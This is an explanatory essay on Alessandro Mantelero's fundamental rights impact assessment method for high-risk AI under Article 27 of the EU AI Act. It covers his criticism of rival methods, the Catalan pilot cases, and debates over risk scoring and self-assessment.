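The treaty's effect on companies will vary because each party can either apply the obligations to private organisations or address the risks those organisations create through other measures. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so companies operating in the EU will largely follow the requirements of that law.

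## How did he adapt the model to the EU AI Act, and has it been tested?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It lists what the assessment must contain but gives no method for judging whether a risk is large or small. Mantelero wrote *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* to supply that method, and then led a project in Catalonia that tested it on real systems.

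### What Article 27 requires

The duty in Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt, even if they use high-risk AI to hire or dismiss staff. Providers are also exempt, so Article 27 would not have required Mattel to assess Hello Barbie. Other parts of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to consider fundamental rights, and Mantelero intends his method for these providers too.

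Before using a system for the first time, the deployer must set out:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

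The European Parliament's 2023 version went further and covered nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through Assessment* that it also required deployers to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The final text dropped all of this. Article 27 requires a deployer to report a serious risk but does not itself prevent the deployer from going ahead.

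### When the duty applies

Deployers were due to start carrying out FRIAs on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so no deployer has yet had to carry out a FRIA under the Act. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply also have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly.

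The Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop a questionnaire template for deployers. The Omnibus keeps this requirement but sets no deadline.

The Omnibus also changes how a FRIA relates to a DPIA. Originally, the FRIA had to "complement" any DPIA that already met some of the requirements. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids repetition but could carry weak analysis into the FRIA. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) write in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, the report on the Catalan project, that organisations often do the rights part of a DPIA badly.

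### Three stages and an opening question

Mantelero divides a FRIA into planning, risk analysis and risk management. These stages correspond to the items in Article 27 and largely follow the steps of his earlier HRIA. Assessors can stop after the planning stage if it clearly shows that the system threatens nobody's rights.

He wants the planning stage to start with his earlier "Question Zero", whether the deployer needs AI at all. Article 27 omits this question, and its list begins with how the deployer will use the system, as if the decision to use it had already been made. Masai and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's criticism that risk regulation generally rests on the assumption that people will use a technology and is aimed only at fixing it. This criticism fits Article 27 but applies less to Mantelero's version.

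Assessors also have to look beyond the software to the equipment it relies on and the setting where it is used. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that detects cancer poorly because the scanner supplies low-quality images, which endangers the right to health even if the AI itself works well. They also suggest that the same AI video surveillance system may be proportionate in a high-crime area and unjustified elsewhere.

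This is one reason Mantelero considers a questionnaire insufficient. It can remind assessors what to look at during planning, but nobody can write a list that covers every use of AI in every setting. A list of answers also does not show how serious a problem is. A deployer may correctly tick a box saying its system could discriminate without knowing whether this would affect a few applicants or most of them, or how easily they could have the decision corrected. Experts have to estimate this, which is why he says a layperson cannot carry out a FRIA alone.

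The AI Office's template could conflict with this view, because the Act calls for a questionnaire that lets deployers comply "in a simplified manner". There is no conflict if deployers have to give a reasoned estimate of the risk to each right. But if the questionnaire consists mostly of boxes to tick, they could meet their legal duty without making that estimate, which Mantelero considers essential.

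### His criticism of other methods

Mantelero examined several existing methods and found that they either gave rights too little weight or estimated risk badly.

The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire for public bodies that automate decisions. In the version he examined, effects on rights accounted for at most 20 of 126 points and other features of the project made up the rest, so a system could score badly on rights and still have a modest total.

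Mantelero next criticizes a 2021 proposal for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. The proposal added the severity score to the likelihood score, so one extra point of severity raised the total by the same amount whether the harm was almost certain or very improbable. It also counted the people affected in absolute numbers. If an AI system harmed every patient with a rare disease, the number affected could still receive the lowest score because so few people have it. Mantelero's exposure scale, which uses proportions instead, would give the same harm the highest score.

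Using shares has the opposite weakness. A harm to 2% of the users of a service with 100 million users affects two million people, but they would count as "few" on Mantelero's scale. An assessor would need both the share and the number of people affected to see the problem.

Under the Dutch government's method, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, assessors consider how seriously a system would infringe a right but not how probable the infringement is, so they cannot distinguish likely dangers from unlikely ones. This omission matters less when the infringement is certain. For example, a camera network that identifies everyone in a square affects their privacy whenever it is switched on, so assessors only need to determine how badly it does so and whether the police can justify it.

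These criticisms apply to the versions available when he wrote. The HUDERIA methodology that the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024 is more general than the 2021 proposal. Assessors using it consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of harm, without relying on the formula he criticised. This avoids the problem with addition but leaves assessors more freedom in how they combine these factors.

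### What he changed in his own model

The 2024 version keeps the four variables from *Beyond Data* (probability, exposure, gravity and effort) but replaces the numbers with labels from low to very high. This suits a method based on expert judgement, because a figure such as 12 looked like a measurement. Assessors still combine the ratings using tables, so the results depend as much as before on how he drew up the tables.

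He also now rejects any combined score for all rights, which the book had allowed with reservations. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system that has a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression. Its overall impact is not medium, because better protection of one right does not compensate for the loss of another.

The third change is that the 2024 article treats mitigation as reducing the likelihood of harm, not its severity. In the Hello Barbie example, the improved design had also lowered the gravity of the harm to privacy from 3 to 2, but under the new rule gravity would stay at 3. With the 2022 tables, severity would then be 5 instead of 3, but both count as medium, so the doll's final rating would be the same.

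The new rule prevents a company from claiming that a serious harm has become minor just because it is now improbable. But some measures do make harm less severe. If a doll avoids personal questions, a leaked recording will usually reveal less about the child. Article 27 also requires deployers to plan for complaints. A good complaints procedure mainly makes wrong decisions easier to reverse, though it may not make them less likely, and ease of reversal is part of severity by Mantelero's definition.

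A larger change is that the FRIA model has nothing equivalent to HRESIA's ethical and social layer, because Article 27 of the Act covers only fundamental rights. A town council could complete a FRIA without asking whether its residents want the system.

### The Catalan project

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) runs a network for data protection officers, the staff who oversee an organisation's compliance with data protection law. From 2024, a working group in this network, led by Mantelero, developed a FRIA template and applied it to AI projects at its members' organisations. APDCAT presented the results to the Catalan Parliament on 28 January 2025.

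The report contains four cases, in areas that the AI Act lists as high-risk. Each organisation supplied one of Mantelero's co-authors:

| Organisation | Co-author | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Polytechnic University of Catalonia | Cristina Guzmán | Education |
| CaixaBank, a Spanish bank | Esther García | Management of workers |
| University of Barcelona | Ruben Ortiz | Health care |
| Sant Feliu de Llobregat town council | M. Ascensión Moro | Welfare services |

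The CaixaBank case shows that the method can be used beyond Article 27, which would probably not require a private bank to assess a tool for managing its own staff.

According to APDCAT (2025), the assessments identified risks that the organisations could mitigate. Mantelero and colleagues report that the planning questionnaire covered all the relevant areas, provided that assessors added questions specific to their case. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) says the cases showed the need for multidisciplinary teams and for internal experts throughout the assessment. The Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that people with the right background could complete a first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment "with limited effort".

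This is better evidence than the Hello Barbie example, because the assessors worked for the organisations concerned and dealt with actual projects. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a university or a town council can use the template. But the people who judged the method a success had developed it themselves, and its author guided the work. A council that downloads the template will not have that guidance, so its assessment may take far more effort.

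Four cases of this kind also cannot show that the scores are reliable. To test that, two teams would have to assess the same system separately and compare their ratings. The cases cannot show that a FRIA prevents harm either, which would require researchers to follow the systems in use, ideally alongside similar systems that nobody had assessed. The report lists 16 participants from universities, public bodies, a health foundation and CaixaBank. None represents an organisation of students, workers, patients or benefit claimants.

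After the report, APDCAT presented the model in Brazil, where it referred to five real cases and invited organisations to submit more. In its award entry, APDCAT says that the Catalan government, other Catalan institutions, and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted the model. On another occasion it added Brazil to the list, without naming the Brazilian body. The Croatian authority has published the full report in Croatian. We know from these announcements that regulators find the model useful enough to recommend, but not how many organisations have completed a FRIA with it.

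In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) test a rival method, FRIAct, on a case they call LoanLens. FRIAct combines a questionnaire with a risk matrix, which makes it closer to Mantelero's model than the Canadian tool, which relies on a questionnaire alone.

### Can a violation of rights be a matter of degree?

Critics of rights-based risk assessment object that a public body either respects a right or violates it, so a deployer should not be able to call discrimination a "medium" risk and carry on. Risk assessment was developed for physical, economic and environmental harms, and its use for harm to values is newer. Masai and colleagues note that the older kinds of harm have established procedures. They use Mantelero's article to describe what a FRIA is, but they criticize FRIAs in general.

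Mantelero's answer relies on how courts treat most rights. Privacy and freedom of assembly, for example, are not absolute, and a court asks whether an interference with them is proportionate to its purpose. The case of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, illustrates this. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, presents it as an example of algorithmic harm. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges reached this yes-or-no decision by weighing the intrusion against the benefits of preventing fraud. An assessor has to make a similar judgement before any harm has occurred, with less information.

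This is persuasive for most rights, but not for absolute ones. No public interest can justify exposing someone to torture, so a moderate rating would not justify using an AI system in asylum cases if it could contribute to sending people back to torture. Exposure also fits poorly with legal reasoning, since a court does not consider a violation less serious for the victim just because few others suffered it. The ratings are more defensible as a way to decide which problems to deal with first than as a test of what is lawful. Mantelero allows a risk to remain high after mitigation if the benefits justify it, but the tables cannot be used to determine whether they do.

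### Does self-assessment protect anyone?

A deployer that wants to use a system has an interest in finding that the risks are low. Mantelero thought self-assessment inadequate for a project like Toronto's Quayside, yet Article 27 allows it for any public body, whatever the size of the project. The deployer must notify the authority but does not need its approval.

He answers that a structured assessment gives outsiders something to check. If a deployer has to record the level of each risk before and after mitigation, an authority can ask the deployer for its reasons. Mantelero and colleagues add that data protection authorities could step in under Article 35 of the GDPR if deployers neglect their FRIAs or the AI Act's authorities fail to enforce them. Data protection authorities could do this only where a system uses personal data, but they need not wait until December 2027, because the GDPR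 already applies.

The protection therefore depends on whether the authorities have the staff and the will to read the assessments. Deployers need resources too. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for the use of artificial intelligence*, a comparative study of methods for the public sector, lists technical capacity, supervision and citizen participation among the difficulties.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, addresses the same danger in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide has five phases and is mainly for public authorities, whereas the Catalan model also addresses the companies that design AI. ECNL and Mantelero both warn against reducing a FRIA to a checklist, and both want it to influence the decision to use a system instead of justifying that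 decision afterwards. ECNL's warnings are about how organisations may carry out FRIAs in general, not about his model. ECNL treats the FRIA chiefly as a way to organise discussion within an institution, while Mantelero puts more weight on estimating the level of risk.

### Groups and combined harms

Article 27 mentions groups as well as individuals, and Mantelero's use of exposure helps assessors notice small groups that they would overlook with an absolute count. But the result depends on which group the assessor chooses. For example, a system for allocating benefits might work well for women and for migrants in general, but often reject older migrant women. An assessor who considers women and migrants separately may find low exposure in both groups and miss the problem. The method allows assessors to treat older migrant women as a separate group, but they have to identify that group themselves.

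Mantelero favours consultation, but the final AI Act does not require it. Masai and colleagues describe the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as an expert procedure that needs no stakeholder participation. They argue that decisions based only on expert analysis can miss how different social groups understand a problem.

Harm can also build up across several rights. A person might lose a benefit because of an error, have to reveal private information to challenge it, and then wait months for a hearing. Each effect could receive a medium rating. Because Mantelero scores every right separately and rejects a combined score, no rating would reflect how badly the person was affected overall. An assessor could still describe the cumulative effect on one person in words, as he expects the team to do for a whole district in the Toronto example. The FRIA could require this description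 without adding up any scores.
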